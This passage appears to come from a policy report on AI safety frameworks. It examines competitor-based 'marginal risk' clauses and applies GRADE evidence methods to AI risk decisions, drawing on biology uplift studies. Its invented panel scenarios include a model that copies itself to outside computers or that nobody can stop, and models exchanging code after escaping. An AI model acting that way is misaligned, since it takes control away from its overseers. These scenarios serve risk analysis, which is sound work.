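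Mistakes in the first two steps don't cancel out. If the company overestimates the competitor's model or underestimates the competitor's safeguards, it may wrongly lower its own safeguards, whereas the opposite mistakes lead it to leave them as they are. A company under commercial pressure may also want to believe that its competitor is careless.

For deliberate misuse, the third step holds only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues rate the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold. Attackers may prefer a famous model to a more dangerous one they have never heard of. Moving from an online service to an open-weight model can take computing power and technical skill. And an attacker might use one model for the parts of a task that the other does badly.

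These conditions can change the answer a great deal. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of novices complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 11% with a competitor's open-weight model, and 12% with the company's own model when its safeguards are off. Suppose also that the safeguards block all dangerous help when they are on.

| What novices do | Success with safeguards on | Success with safeguards off | Rise (percentage points) |
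|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the company blocks switches to the open-weight model | 11% | 12% | 1 |
| 60% switch, and 40% go back to the tools of 2021 | 7.4% | 12% | 4.6 |
| As above, but the 60% would use both models together and succeed 15% of the time | 7.4% | 13.8% | 6.4 |

The company that assumes everyone switches would report an increase of one percentage point. That estimate could be wrong by a factor of more than six, even if the company had measured both models perfectly. To defend it, the company would need evidence about how attackers choose their tools, which tests of the models can't provide.

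### Accidents and loss of control

The argument for these clauses fits deliberate misuse best, because an attacker may need only one capable model. Accidents happen to whoever is using a model at the time, so one company's carelessness doesn't make another company's users any safer.

Suppose bad health advice seriously harms one in every million users of a chatbot with good safeguards, and one in every 100,000 users of a chatbot with poor ones. If a company with 50 million users lowers its good safeguards to match a competitor's poor ones, the number of its users seriously harmed rises from 50 to 500. The competitor's users face the same risk as before, so the total across both companies rises by 450. Williams and colleagues apply the same reasoning to models that assist with suicide attempts or worsen people's mental health.

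They think total risk is even less likely to stay about the same when people could lose control of an AI system. As with the two careless laboratories in the previous section, a second unsafe model can add nearly as much risk as the first. The models might also make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code after they escape.

A clause that covers every kind of risk is therefore too broad. OpenAI's clause applies to all its tracked categories, including AI that improves itself, although its condition about overall risk should prevent the company from using it where a second unsafe model would add to the danger. A narrower clause could apply only to misuse and only where the company had evidence that attackers would switch models.

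### Changing the policy instead of using the clause

A company can also respond to competitors by rewriting its framework. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 the company added the broader clause about competitors without equivalent safeguards.

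Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. The old versions had committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that it had dropped this pledge. One executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* identifies a collective action problem as the main justification: if one developer slowed down to improve safety while others carried on, less responsible companies could take the lead.

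Anthropic acknowledged in July 2026 that this situation "has not yet arisen" and called the change preparation for it. The current version of the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix adds commitments that depend on competitors in the opposite way to the old clause. They are meant to keep Anthropic in line with its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

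Anthropic can still argue that its models add relatively little to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but if it considers the industry's total risk high and uses this argument to help justify going ahead, it must now publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the report must be approved by the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

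Anthropic also promises to report in absolute terms the risk that remains after safeguards, even when its own contribution is small. Readers would then get an estimate of the total risk along with the marginal argument. The word "unavoidably" still needs evidence, because some of the risk from other developers might be avoidable if Anthropic's decision influenced theirs.

Competitors can affect OpenAI's decisions even if the company never uses its clause on marginal risk. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group that recommends safeguards to OpenAI's leaders, already considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The duty to make a public announcement is part of the separate marginal risk clause, so the lack of an announcement wouldn't prove that competitors' safeguards had no influence.

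The changes OpenAI announced in August 2026 tightened its safeguards. The company paused some training for two weeks and introduced monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI attributed these steps to the Hugging Face incident, Astra's abilities and rapid progress in its own research.

### Comparators in law

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to help show they comply with the AI Act, has one rule that resembles the competitor clauses. Its sixth commitment requires developers to protect their models against theft and unauthorised access. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download.

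This is a sensible use of a post-AI comparator, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than what is already freely available. The exemption could still fail if the stolen model is worse in general but better at one dangerous task, or if the thief uses it together with a free one. Williams and colleagues find it unclear whether a company may also use competitors' models to justify weaker safety measures, such as filters on a model's answers, which fall under a separate commitment.

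The Code also has a category of "similarly safe or safer" models, in which a developer compares its new model with a reference model. There must be good reason to consider the reference model's risks acceptable, so a careless competitor's model shouldn't qualify. If the new model poses no more of a particular risk than the reference model, the developer can skip some of the testing, including independent external evaluation. This resembles the European transport rule in the previous section, except that the transport rule assumes the existing risk is acceptable, while the Code requires a judgement that it is.

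California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, uses a pre-AI comparator in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition excludes risk from information a model provides if the public can get that information in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model), so a developer can cite a textbook or a website but not a competitor's chatbot.

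The exclusion covers only information. If a model plans and carries out a cyberattack, the developer can't use the exclusion just because a manual describes the method. The phrase "substantially similar form" could also cause disputes. For example, a model might collect facts from forty scientific papers, put them in order and correct a novice's mistakes. Each fact would be public even though the combined instructions were not. Web pages written with AI also complicate the exclusion, just as they prevent internet search from being a clean pre-AI comparator.

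The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 concerned harm that a model had caused or materially enabled. "Materially enabled" implies a comparison without identifying what to compare the model with. The state later agreed to amendments that brought the act closer to California's law, so the final text may contain a similar exclusion, but a developer would need to check.

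A company's own comparator can also acquire legal importance, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the European Code. It repeats the 2021 comparator for novices and biological or chemical threats. Its lowest tier covers models with a minimal advantage over public information or search engines. Anthropic deals with SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents.

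A company that weakens its safeguards because of a competitor may also face claims for damages. Williams and colleagues compare the company to the owner of one of five asbestos mines where the same worker spent time. Exposure at any two of the mines is enough to cause a fatal cancer, so each owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even if it had protected him. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable. An AI company that had once introduced a safeguard would also find it hard to claim that it couldn't have foreseen the risk.

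### One model under three rules

The invented model from the earlier table shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose success means producing a known biological threat. With the model's safeguards off, 12% of novices using it succeed, compared with 11% using the best open-weight model and 2% using 2021 tools. Suppose also that the model is slightly more capable in general than the open-weight one, and that a month later somebody publishes the weights of a model that is better at everything.

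| Rule | Comparator | Verdict at first | Verdict a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High threshold | Tools of 2021 | Probably crosses it: 12% against 2% | The same |
| Meta's critical threshold | Everything else available | Probably doesn't cross it: 12% against 11% | Doesn't cross it |
| The European Code's security commitment | The most capable open-weight model | The commitment applies | The model is exempt |

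OpenAI's verdict doesn't change because its comparator is the tools of 2021, which nothing released in 2026 can affect. Meta's first verdict depends on whether "would not occur" refers to a type of attack or to individual attacks. If it refers to a type, an attack of that type could occur without this model, so the model isn't critical. The model might be critical if the phrase refers to individual attacks. If 1,000 novices tried, about 120 would succeed with the model and 110 without it, and the ten additional attacks might not have occurred otherwise.

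The assessment under the Code changes even though the model stays the same. The company could then relax its protection against theft without breaking the security commitment. But it would not have the same reason to switch off the filters in its online service, because 40% of the people the filters block might not use the open-weight model at all.

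## Choosing outcomes and deciding which are critical

In the invented example of one model under three rules, the only outcome was a novice's success in producing a known biological threat. A company deciding whether to release that model would have to consider other outcomes too, such as cyberattacks it might enable, harm it might do to users, and the benefits doctors and engineers would lose without it. GRADE has a procedure for listing such outcomes and deciding which are most important.

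### Listing and scoring outcomes

The people responsible for the decision list every outcome that could matter to it, good or bad, before they look at any studies. CDC's *Choosing and Ranking Outcomes*, a guide for the committee that advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on vaccines, explains that people who read the literature first may list only the outcomes they find there.

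They then score each outcome from 1 to 9 for its importance to the decision.

| Score | Meaning | What happens to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 7–9 | Critical | It goes into the evidence table and has the most influence on the recommendation |
| 4–6 | Important but not critical | It goes into the evidence table and has less influence |
| 1–3 | Of limited importance | It usually stays out of the table |

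At CDC, each member of the group scores the outcomes separately. The group then keeps the five to seven that rank highest, at least one of which must be an undesirable effect. Cochrane's *Selecting outcomes to be addressed for studies included in the review* recommends as few critical outcomes as possible, normally including at least one potential benefit and one potential harm.

CDC recommends looking at the range of scores as well as the mean, because the mean can hide disagreement. Suppose four of eight panel members give the outcome "people lose control of an AI system" a 9 and the other four give it a 3. The mean is 6, so the outcome counts as important but not critical, although no panel member rated it that way.

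WHO used this procedure in 2006 to advise doctors on H5N1, a bird flu virus that killed as many as half of the people who caught it. The main question was whether to treat patients with antiviral drugs such as oseltamivir. Two reviewers drafted a list of outcomes, which the panel's chair, WHO staff and scientific reviewers then scored independently (Schünemann, Hill and colleagues, 2007, *Transparent Development of the WHO Rapid Advice Guidelines*). The panel settled on five critical outcomes for treatment: death, length of hospital stay, complications in the lower airways, drug resistance and serious adverse effects (WHO, 2006).

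No controlled trial had tested the drugs in H5N1 patients, so most of the usable data came from trials in seasonal flu, where some of the important outcomes were rare or unmeasured. A panel that chose its outcomes from those trials could easily have ended up with a list of outcomes suited to seasonal flu.

The panel gave the same outcome different weight in different comparisons. It recommended oseltamivir while placing a relatively low value on avoiding drug resistance, because patients were likely to die and had no known effective alternative. For amantadine, another antiviral, it placed a high value on avoiding resistance if doctors could use oseltamivir or a related drug instead, and a low value if they couldn't. A panel that changes the comparator in an AI question should therefore recheck its scores. For example, users' annoyance when a filter blocks harmless requests matters more if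 another safeguard would work as well without blocking them.

### Scoring again after the evidence is in

In the GRADE handbook, Schünemann and colleagues illustrate the second round of scoring with screening for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's largest artery that can burst. A panel would probably begin by rating deaths from all causes as critical. The studies might then show clearly that screening prevents deaths from aneurysms without showing a fall in total deaths, perhaps because random variation in other causes of death hides it. The panel may decide that the fall in aneurysm deaths is reason enough to screen, in which case total deaths are no longer critical.

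A government considering identity checks for AI services with strong hacking abilities could face something similar. It might rate national losses from cybercrime as critical, then find good evidence that the checks reduce attacks made with those services, while national losses vary too much to reveal any effect. It could reasonably act on the evidence about attacks, but only if it had reason to think that criminals weren't switching to other tools.

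An outcome can also lose its critical status because it turns out to be very rare. This works for many drug side effects but is dangerous for AI catastrophes, which could matter greatly even if very rare. A catastrophe may also not have happened yet because it would take a more capable model than any released so far.

### Rows without evidence

An outcome that nobody has studied stays in the evidence table as an empty row. This differs from a row for an event that researchers looked for but did not find. Schünemann and colleagues give an example of such an event in Cochrane's handbook. In nine trials of compression stockings on long flights, none of the 2,821 travellers died or had a blood clot reach their lungs. The table lists the stockings' effect on both outcomes as "not estimable", with a note that the certainty may still be high if the researchers checked properly and the event did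 not occur.

If an event has not occurred in n independent cases, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability at about 3/n. For 2,821 travellers, the limit is roughly 1 in 940. For 100 AI models released without a catastrophe, it would be 3% per release, which is far too high to be reassuring. Even that figure assumes that the next model is like the previous 100.

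### Whose scores count

Schünemann and colleagues expect outcome scores to differ between patients, doctors and officials, and between cultures. A panel can take the viewpoint of individual patients or of a whole health system, but its scores for health outcomes should reflect the perspective of the people affected. For example, a doctor might consider daily nausea a minor side effect when the patient who has to live with it might not.

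Ideally, the panel reviews research on what those people value. If there is none, panel members have to rely on their own experience with those people. The WHO team also asked a network of health care consumers to score the H5N1 outcomes, but only four replied, and they reported difficulties with the task. Their scores did not differ importantly from the panel's.

Perspective can also determine which outcomes are included. In one of the handbook's examples, a pharmacy that considers only its own budget ignores the money a drug saves by preventing strokes. An AI developer that considered only its own costs might count fines and lost customers but leave out the losses of a hospital whose network an attacker shut down with the model's help.

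When someone misuses a model, the people affected are mostly not its users. Yet without regulation, AI companies decide how much risk is acceptable, as *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) points out. The paper suggests surveying affected populations as one place to start. Such surveys would be hard to design, since most people have had little reason to compare a cyberattack with a loss of control over AI.

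### Two panels and one release

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights or offer the model only as an online service with its safeguards on. Two panels, one of security officials and one of doctors and patient representatives, each score seven outcomes that could occur in the next two years. The scores are invented.

| Outcome | Security panel | Health panel | A reason they might differ |
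|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from a deliberate attack | 9 | 8 | They mostly agree |
| Economic damage from cyberattacks | 8 | 5 | How far money can matter beside lives |
| Deaths after people lose control of the model | 9 | 4 | Whether this could happen within two years |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 5 | 7 | Whether the effects would last |
| Serious harm to individual users, such as suicide | 5 | 9 | Whether scattered deaths matter as much as deaths in one event |
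| Medical and scientific research | 5 | 8 | Whether an online service would be enough for researchers |
| Attacks that defenders prevent | 8 | 5 | How much defenders need to modify the model |

Each panel has four critical outcomes, but the panels share only one, deaths from an attack. They could agree about every result in the same studies and still disagree about whether to publish.

Some of these disagreements are about values. A panel might consider an attack that killed 500 people worse than the suicides of 500 users after talking to a model. Because the death tolls are equal, the panel would have to give another reason, such as that the attack could lead to further attacks or disrupt a whole country.

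The disagreement about loss of control is different, because a panellist who gives it a 4 because it seems unlikely has already answered part of the question the evidence is meant to answer. It would be better to score how much such deaths would matter to the decision before considering how likely they are.

"Loss of control" also needs a definition, because it could end in many ways, which Caputo and colleagues note makes its severity hard to estimate. For harms that are hard to measure, they suggest writing representative scenarios, with the full scenario in the highest risk category and partial versions in lower ones. A panel could have one row for a model that copies itself to outside computers before staff regain control, and another for a model that nobody manages to stop. Caputo and colleagues consider damage to the information environment and to fundamental rights inherently qualitative,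 so the row for manipulation may also need scenarios.

The benefits also need careful definition. If the figure for economic damage already accounts for the attacks that defenders prevent, listing prevented attacks as a separate benefit counts them twice. Caputo and colleagues favour considering benefits alongside risks, but say that comparing the two effectively requires better measurements.

### The outcomes institutions treat as critical

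AI companies and governments single out some harms in their rules, though they don't score outcomes from 1 to 9. The European Code of Practice names four systemic risks that developers must always assess. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has three tracked categories. The Frontier Model Forum found an emerging consensus on three domains, and each of its members' frameworks covers at least two of them.

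| Source | Harms it singles out | How large the harm has to be |
|---|---|---|
| European Code | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | The list gives no figure |
| SB 53 | Expert-level help with the same kinds of weapon; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model that evades control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
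| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Frontier Model Forum | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; advanced autonomous behaviour | Severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars in damage |

All four lists include weapons and cyberattacks, but only the European one includes manipulation. None includes harm to individual users, although a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could cause more than 50 deaths one at a time. SB 53's threshold would not cover those deaths because they would not come from a single incident. Developers may deal with such harms in other policies.

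The lists also leave out benefits, which makes sense for rules about when to add safeguards. But a company that used one of them to choose outcomes for a release decision would mistakenly leave benefits out of that decision. CDC guards against the opposite mistake, leaving out harms, by requiring at least one undesirable effect among the outcomes.

Some of the criteria for including a risk differ from GRADE's. The Forum says safety frameworks are most valuable for risks that are severe, credible, higher than with existing tools, and either sudden or irreversible. Severity and irreversibility are reasons to consider an outcome important, but GRADE users would wait for the evidence to judge whether the risk is credible and whether the model adds to it. OpenAI's criteria also require a risk to be measurable, which conflicts with the rule against choosing outcomes by what people can measure.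 This requirement is understandable, because a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. OpenAI keeps a separate list of research categories for risks that don't yet meet its criteria, which partly serves the same purpose as an empty row.

The thresholds also imply very different trade-offs between lives and money. SB 53's figures of $1 billion and 50 people work out at $20 million per person. OpenAI's are vaguer, but hundreds of billions of dollars and thousands of people work out at something like $100 million per person. The UK's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites, classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds, which is at least £10 million per death. A panel that combines "deaths or economic damage" in one outcome has to accept some such rate, even though nobody proposed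 these figures as the value of a life. The panel can avoid this by putting deaths and economic damage in separate rows.

### Expert rankings of AI risks

The largest recent attempt to rank AI risks is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), 272 international AI experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of the 24 to have at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if developers and governments carried on as usual. MIT Sloan describes the five-year period as a compromise, short enough for grounded answers but long enough to include emerging risks.

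These figures depend a good deal on the definition of "catastrophic". *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary for an online forum, defines it as more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or intangible effects on the scale of a civilisation. Treating the first two thresholds as equivalent values each death at $100,000, far less than any of the rates above. A single severe hurricane can cost more than $100 billion. Because financial loss alone is enough to meet the definition, an expert could give a risk a 10% chance of catastrophe without expecting it to kill anyone.

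The 18 estimates shouldn't be added together as if each described a separate danger, because the risks aren't independent. A model with dangerous capabilities could contribute to several of them. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but the experts didn't predict this.

A study like this can help a panel find candidate outcomes for its list, particularly ones that a company might overlook, but it doesn't replace the panel's own scores. The experts judged AI users and other affected people to be the most vulnerable to the risks, and developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies to be the most responsible for dealing with them. By GRADE's reasoning, the scores should reflect the perspective of users and other affected people, and a survey of AI experts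 is only indirect evidence of that perspective.

### Surrogate outcomes

Nobody can run a trial in which the outcome is deaths from a pandemic, so researchers measure a surrogate outcome instead. Schünemann and colleagues allow a panel to consider surrogates only when it lacks evidence on the outcome that matters. The table still lists that outcome, and raters may lower the certainty of the evidence because it is indirect.

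CDC used this method for a vaccine against smallpox and related viruses. The available evidence was about a surrogate, antibodies in the blood, but the table listed prevention of disease as the outcome. Panel members score the importance of the disease, and the antibodies appear only as the source of the evidence. If there are several surrogates, CDC considers the most direct one first.

For losses from cyberattacks, a model's score on written questions about computer security might be the most indirect surrogate. Solving isolated hacking puzzles is closer to the real outcome, and completing an attack on a simulated company network is closer still. For biological weapons, a volunteer's success at a harmless laboratory procedure is usually a more direct surrogate than a written plan, because the volunteer has to handle the equipment.

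Safety frameworks rely heavily on surrogate outcomes. The Frontier Model Forum cites "PhD level proficiency in biology", Meta's example of a capability that could help bring about a biological attack. A GRADE user would list deaths from a biological attack as the outcome and treat the biology tests as indirect evidence about that outcome. Caputo and colleagues write that capability tests can miss the danger from a model with uneven abilities and may show only the minimum it can do.

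A surrogate outcome can overstate a model's effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 novices attempt a long procedure. Without a model, 200 of them complete the first step, and 5% of those 200 (10 people) finish the procedure. With the model, 400 complete the first step, but the additional 200 are less skilled and only 1% of them (2 people) finish, for a total of 12. The model doubles the number who complete the first step, which is the surrogate, but raises the number who finish the procedure by only 20%.

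Measuring only the first step could also understate the model's effect. If the model helped with the later steps too, so that 10% of the 400 finished, the total would be 40, four times as many as before. A trial of the first step alone would show the same doubling in both cases.

### The lowest rating sets the whole

Someone making a recommendation needs one overall rating of certainty as well as a rating for each outcome. GRADE users normally take the lowest rating among the critical outcomes. In an example from CDC's *Overall Certainty of Evidence*, certainty is high for fewer deaths, moderate for fewer hospital admissions and for more serious adverse events, and low for better quality of life. The first three outcomes are critical and quality of life is important but not critical, so the overall rating is moderate.

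The choice of critical outcomes can change the overall rating without any change in the evidence. Schünemann and colleagues describe the use of antibiotics to prevent infections in patients on ventilators. The evidence that this prevents infections is of high quality, but the evidence on whether it leads to resistant bacteria might be of low quality. The overall rating is then low if the panel considers resistance critical, and high if the panel considers it important but not critical.

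A panel deciding whether to publish a model's weights might obtain the invented ratings below. All four outcomes are critical, and the last column gives the overall rating for the outcomes up to and including that row.

| Critical outcome | Certainty | Overall rating so far |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that defenders prevent | Moderate | Moderate |
| Serious harm to individual users | Moderate | Moderate |
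| Economic damage from cyberattacks | Low | Low |
| Deaths after people lose control of the model | Very low | Very low |

The last row has no direct evidence, only surrogates such as a model's behaviour in tests. This makes the overall rating very low, however good the other evidence is.

This can be seen as a fair warning, because if loss of control could outweigh everything else in the table, nobody should be more confident in the decision than in the evidence about that outcome. The rule also stops a company from presenting careful measurements of minor harms as proof that the release was safe.

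The objection is that the rating becomes uninformative. Nearly every decision about an advanced model has some catastrophic outcome without direct evidence, so nearly every overall rating would be very low. A model that outsiders had tested for months would get the same rating as one that nobody had tested. The H5N1 panel ran into this problem. It had better evidence for oseltamivir than for a related drug, zanamivir, but rated the evidence for both very low overall. Schünemann and colleagues report that panel members asked for this difference to be preserved. A company could also raise its rating by leaving the catastrophe off its list of outcomes.

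Both readings have merit. The overall rating describes confidence in a decision and is a poor way to compare models, but the ratings for separate outcomes still show which model has better evidence behind it. GRADE reserves the overall rating for people who make recommendations, so those who only summarise research don't need it.

The rule has an exception that treats release and restriction differently. A panel doesn't have to lower the overall rating for a poorly understood outcome if better evidence on other critical outcomes already supports the recommendation and the poorly understood one couldn't change it. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of statins, which lower cholesterol. Trials in people at high risk showed with high certainty that statins prevent heart attacks and strokes, but gave only moderate certainty about deaths from heart disease. Most people would take statins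 just to prevent heart attacks and strokes, provided that an increase in deaths was very unlikely, so the overall rating is high.

Suppose good evidence showed that publishing a model's weights would cause cyberattacks whose damage clearly outweighed the benefits. A panel could then recommend against publication with a fairly high overall rating, setting aside a possible loss of control because it would only strengthen the case. The panel would still have to check that withholding the weights wouldn't make a catastrophe more likely, for instance by keeping the model from researchers who study how to control AI. A panel that wanted to recommend publication couldn't set loss of control aside, since a catastrophe could reverse its conclusion.

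Under a similar CDC rule, an outcome with no evidence doesn't affect the overall rating if the group can make its recommendation without that outcome. If the outcome could involve millions of deaths, a panel should have to explain why it can decide without it.

### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

The sepsis example showed that a panel can make a strong recommendation on weak evidence. But *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) says that low certainty leads to conditional recommendations except in special circumstances. The GRADE handbook describes five situations that may justify a strong recommendation despite low certainty. The AI cases here are invented.

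| Situation | Medical example | Possible AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence of benefit when lives are in danger | Plasma or vitamin K for a patient on a blood thinner who is bleeding inside the skull | Give a hospital under cyberattack early access to a model that may help its defenders |
| Weak evidence of benefit, strong evidence of harm or high cost | Advise against head-to-toe scans to look for cancer | Reject a filter that blocks many harmless medical questions and may stop few attacks |
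| Weak evidence that two options work equally well, strong evidence that one does less harm | Treat the bacterial infection behind an early stomach lymphoma before trying radiation or surgery | Choose the model that leaks less private data if both seem equally useful |
| Strong evidence that two options work equally well, weak evidence that one does harm | Avoid certain blood pressure drugs in pregnancy | Withdraw the version of a chatbot that may encourage self-harm if another is as useful |
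| Strong evidence of modest benefit, weak evidence of possible catastrophe | Advise against testosterone for men with prostate cancer or at risk of it | Withhold a model's weights if publication would save companies a little money but might help someone build a weapon |

In all five cases, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence showed it was wrong. This is easier to claim for withholding weights than for publishing them, because a developer can reverse only the decision to withhold. Researchers would still lose the use of the weights while they were withheld.

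The fifth situation seems to fit AI catastrophes, but it requires some evidence of the catastrophe, even if weak, and benefits that are both modest and well established. People who favour open models would dispute that the benefits are modest, and could point to medical research or defence against hackers. If the benefits might be large but are equally uncertain, this situation doesn't apply and the panel has to argue its case another way.

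WHO's panel made 15 strong recommendations out of 27, although the evidence was very weak overall. In 11 of the 15, it advised doctors not to do something. The panel based its strong recommendation for oseltamivir on the high risk of death, the lack of alternatives, the low risk of serious side effects, the fairly low cost and the possibility of benefit. It still had to vote, because nobody could be sure that the drug did more good than harm. One member abstained and another wanted a weak recommendation.

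Weak recommendations are harder to use for AI than for medicine. In medicine, a weak recommendation means that most patients would want the treatment but many would not, so each patient can choose. But people can't choose individually whether a model's weights are public. Schünemann and colleagues say that policy-makers should hold a substantial debate among many stakeholders when a recommendation is weak. So a developer with only a weak case for publishing the weights would have reason to consult people outside the company before releasing them.

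## Checking whether a study's control group matches the question

Many studies of AI risk answer a slightly different question from the panel's, because their control groups had tools that the panel's comparator excludes or lacked tools that it includes. GRADE users call this mismatch indirectness, and lower the certainty of the evidence if the mismatch is likely to matter.

### The study as carried out

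In the Core GRADE article on indirectness, Guyatt and colleagues compare each part of the target question with what happened in the study, which can differ from what the investigators planned. For example, they may expect the comparison group to get one standard of care and find that doctors gave another.

To check a control group, a reader writes down the target comparator, finds out what the control participants had, and asks whether the difference would change the effect enough to matter. Often it wouldn't. For example, few people would expect a very different result if the question specifies Google with AI answers blocked and the control group used another search engine without AI answers.

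Guyatt and colleagues seldom rate down evidence for differences between patients, because relative effects tend to be similar across populations. They expect more problems with comparators, especially in trials of a new drug when an effective one already exists. AI researchers are often in this position, since useful models already exist when they test a new one.

Drug trials often have comparators that are too weak. In a review of 49 US trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, seven began enrolling patients into control groups after an earlier trial had shown that a better treatment existed. The drug industry was the main funder of all seven. Makers of newer antipsychotics compared them with excessive doses of an older drug, which made the newer drugs look less toxic by comparison.

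A drug company wants its product to beat the comparator, but an AI developer assessing misuse would rather find that its model adds little. A strong comparator, such as a rival's best model, makes that finding more likely, so readers of a safety assessment should check whether the control group had better tools than the question allows. The same developer has reason to choose a weak comparator when it advertises how useful the model is.

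A study with the wrong comparator can still set an upper limit on the effect. Reviewers wanted to know how well burosumab, a drug for an inherited disorder of phosphate levels, works compared with conventional treatment, but the only trial they found had compared it with a placebo. They treated the trial's result as the largest difference to expect against conventional treatment, and lowered the certainty of the evidence by one level. Similarly, if a new model raises novices' success rate by ten percentage points over search alone, it probably adds no more than ten points over search plus an older model. This reasoning fails if the older model misleads people so badly that they would do better without it.

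### Control participants who use AI

When some people in a trial's comparison group receive the treatment being tested, *GRADE concept 4* (2023) classes this as indirectness rather than a flaw in the trial, because a well-run trial still gives an unbiased estimate for the comparator its participants actually received. Whether to rate down the certainty of the evidence depends on how many people in the comparison group received the treatment and how large the effect appears to be.

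Guyatt and colleagues illustrate this with two drugs for kidney cancer, interferon and sunitinib. Some patients who got worse on interferon then received sunitinib. If both groups had lived equally long, nobody could have told whether the drugs were equally good or whether sunitinib had prolonged survival in the interferon group. But patients who started on sunitinib or related drugs did better. Switching could only have made their advantage look smaller, so Guyatt and colleagues see no need to rate down the conclusion that sunitinib is superior.

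The AI counterpart is a control participant who uses a chatbot or reads the AI summary above the search results. Let e be the effect of using AI, in percentage points, and c the share of the control group that uses it. If everyone in the other group uses AI, and the control participants who use it gain as much as anyone else:

measured difference = (1 − c) × e

Suppose 10% of novices succeed with search and 20% with AI, but 30% of the control group use a chatbot. The control group's success rate is then 13% (0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20%). The measured difference is seven percentage points instead of ten, and novices with AI appear to succeed about 1.5 times as often as the control group instead of twice as often.

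Contamination of this kind moves the control group's results toward the treatment group's, which makes uplift look smaller than it is. If AI makes people worse at the task, contamination hides some of that harm too.

A small amount of contamination matters little. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4 of 76 control participants used some AI and that excluding them changed no conclusion. But if a trial found no uplift and 40% of its control group had used chatbots, a regulator would learn very little from it. If the same trial found a large uplift, that would be good evidence that AI helps, though the trial would probably underestimate how much.

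Whether contamination changes the answer also depends on the threshold in the question. In the example with 30% contamination, a measured difference of seven points is enough to show that AI helps at all, provided the margin of error is small. But if the regulator wants to know whether AI adds at least eight points, the measured result is below that threshold even though the true effect is ten points.

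Some people with access to a model may also not use it, which shrinks the difference in the same way. If 90% of one group and 30% of the other use AI, the measured difference is 60% of e, the effect of using it. Non-use is a problem if the question is about people who use the model, but if the question is about making the model available, non-use is part of the effect being measured.

The target question also determines whether AI use by the control group counts as contamination. A government might ask what a new model adds for people who already have chatbots. A control group without chatbots would not match that question, and the study would probably overstate the effect. Likewise, Guyatt and colleagues consider the kidney cancer trials directly applicable to a review of interferon followed by sunitinib if interferon fails.

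Researchers need a record of what the control group used. Software can log activity on a study laptop, but it won't detect participants using a phone or talking to a chatbot at home that evening. Asking participants afterwards covers more, if they answer honestly. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* calls for direct observation of participants for safety and data collection, and observers could also notice forbidden tools.

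### Control groups in published studies of biology

Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024, one from the research institute RAND and one from OpenAI, that found no significant advantage for people with access to language models. The control group in both studies had only the internet, which was still fairly close to a pre-AI comparator because Google had not yet made AI Overviews a standard part of search.

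Anthropic's 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4 also used an internet-only control group. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trials for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, and that this contributed to the stricter safeguards for Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier uplift studies in general for very small samples, such as 8 to 10 participants. If three of ten people succeed in one group and six of ten in the other, the difference could easily be due to chance.

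Their own study tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people without a science background worked through many tasks, alternating between access to language models and access to only the internet. Another 47 people, who had science backgrounds and could program, each worked under one of the two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

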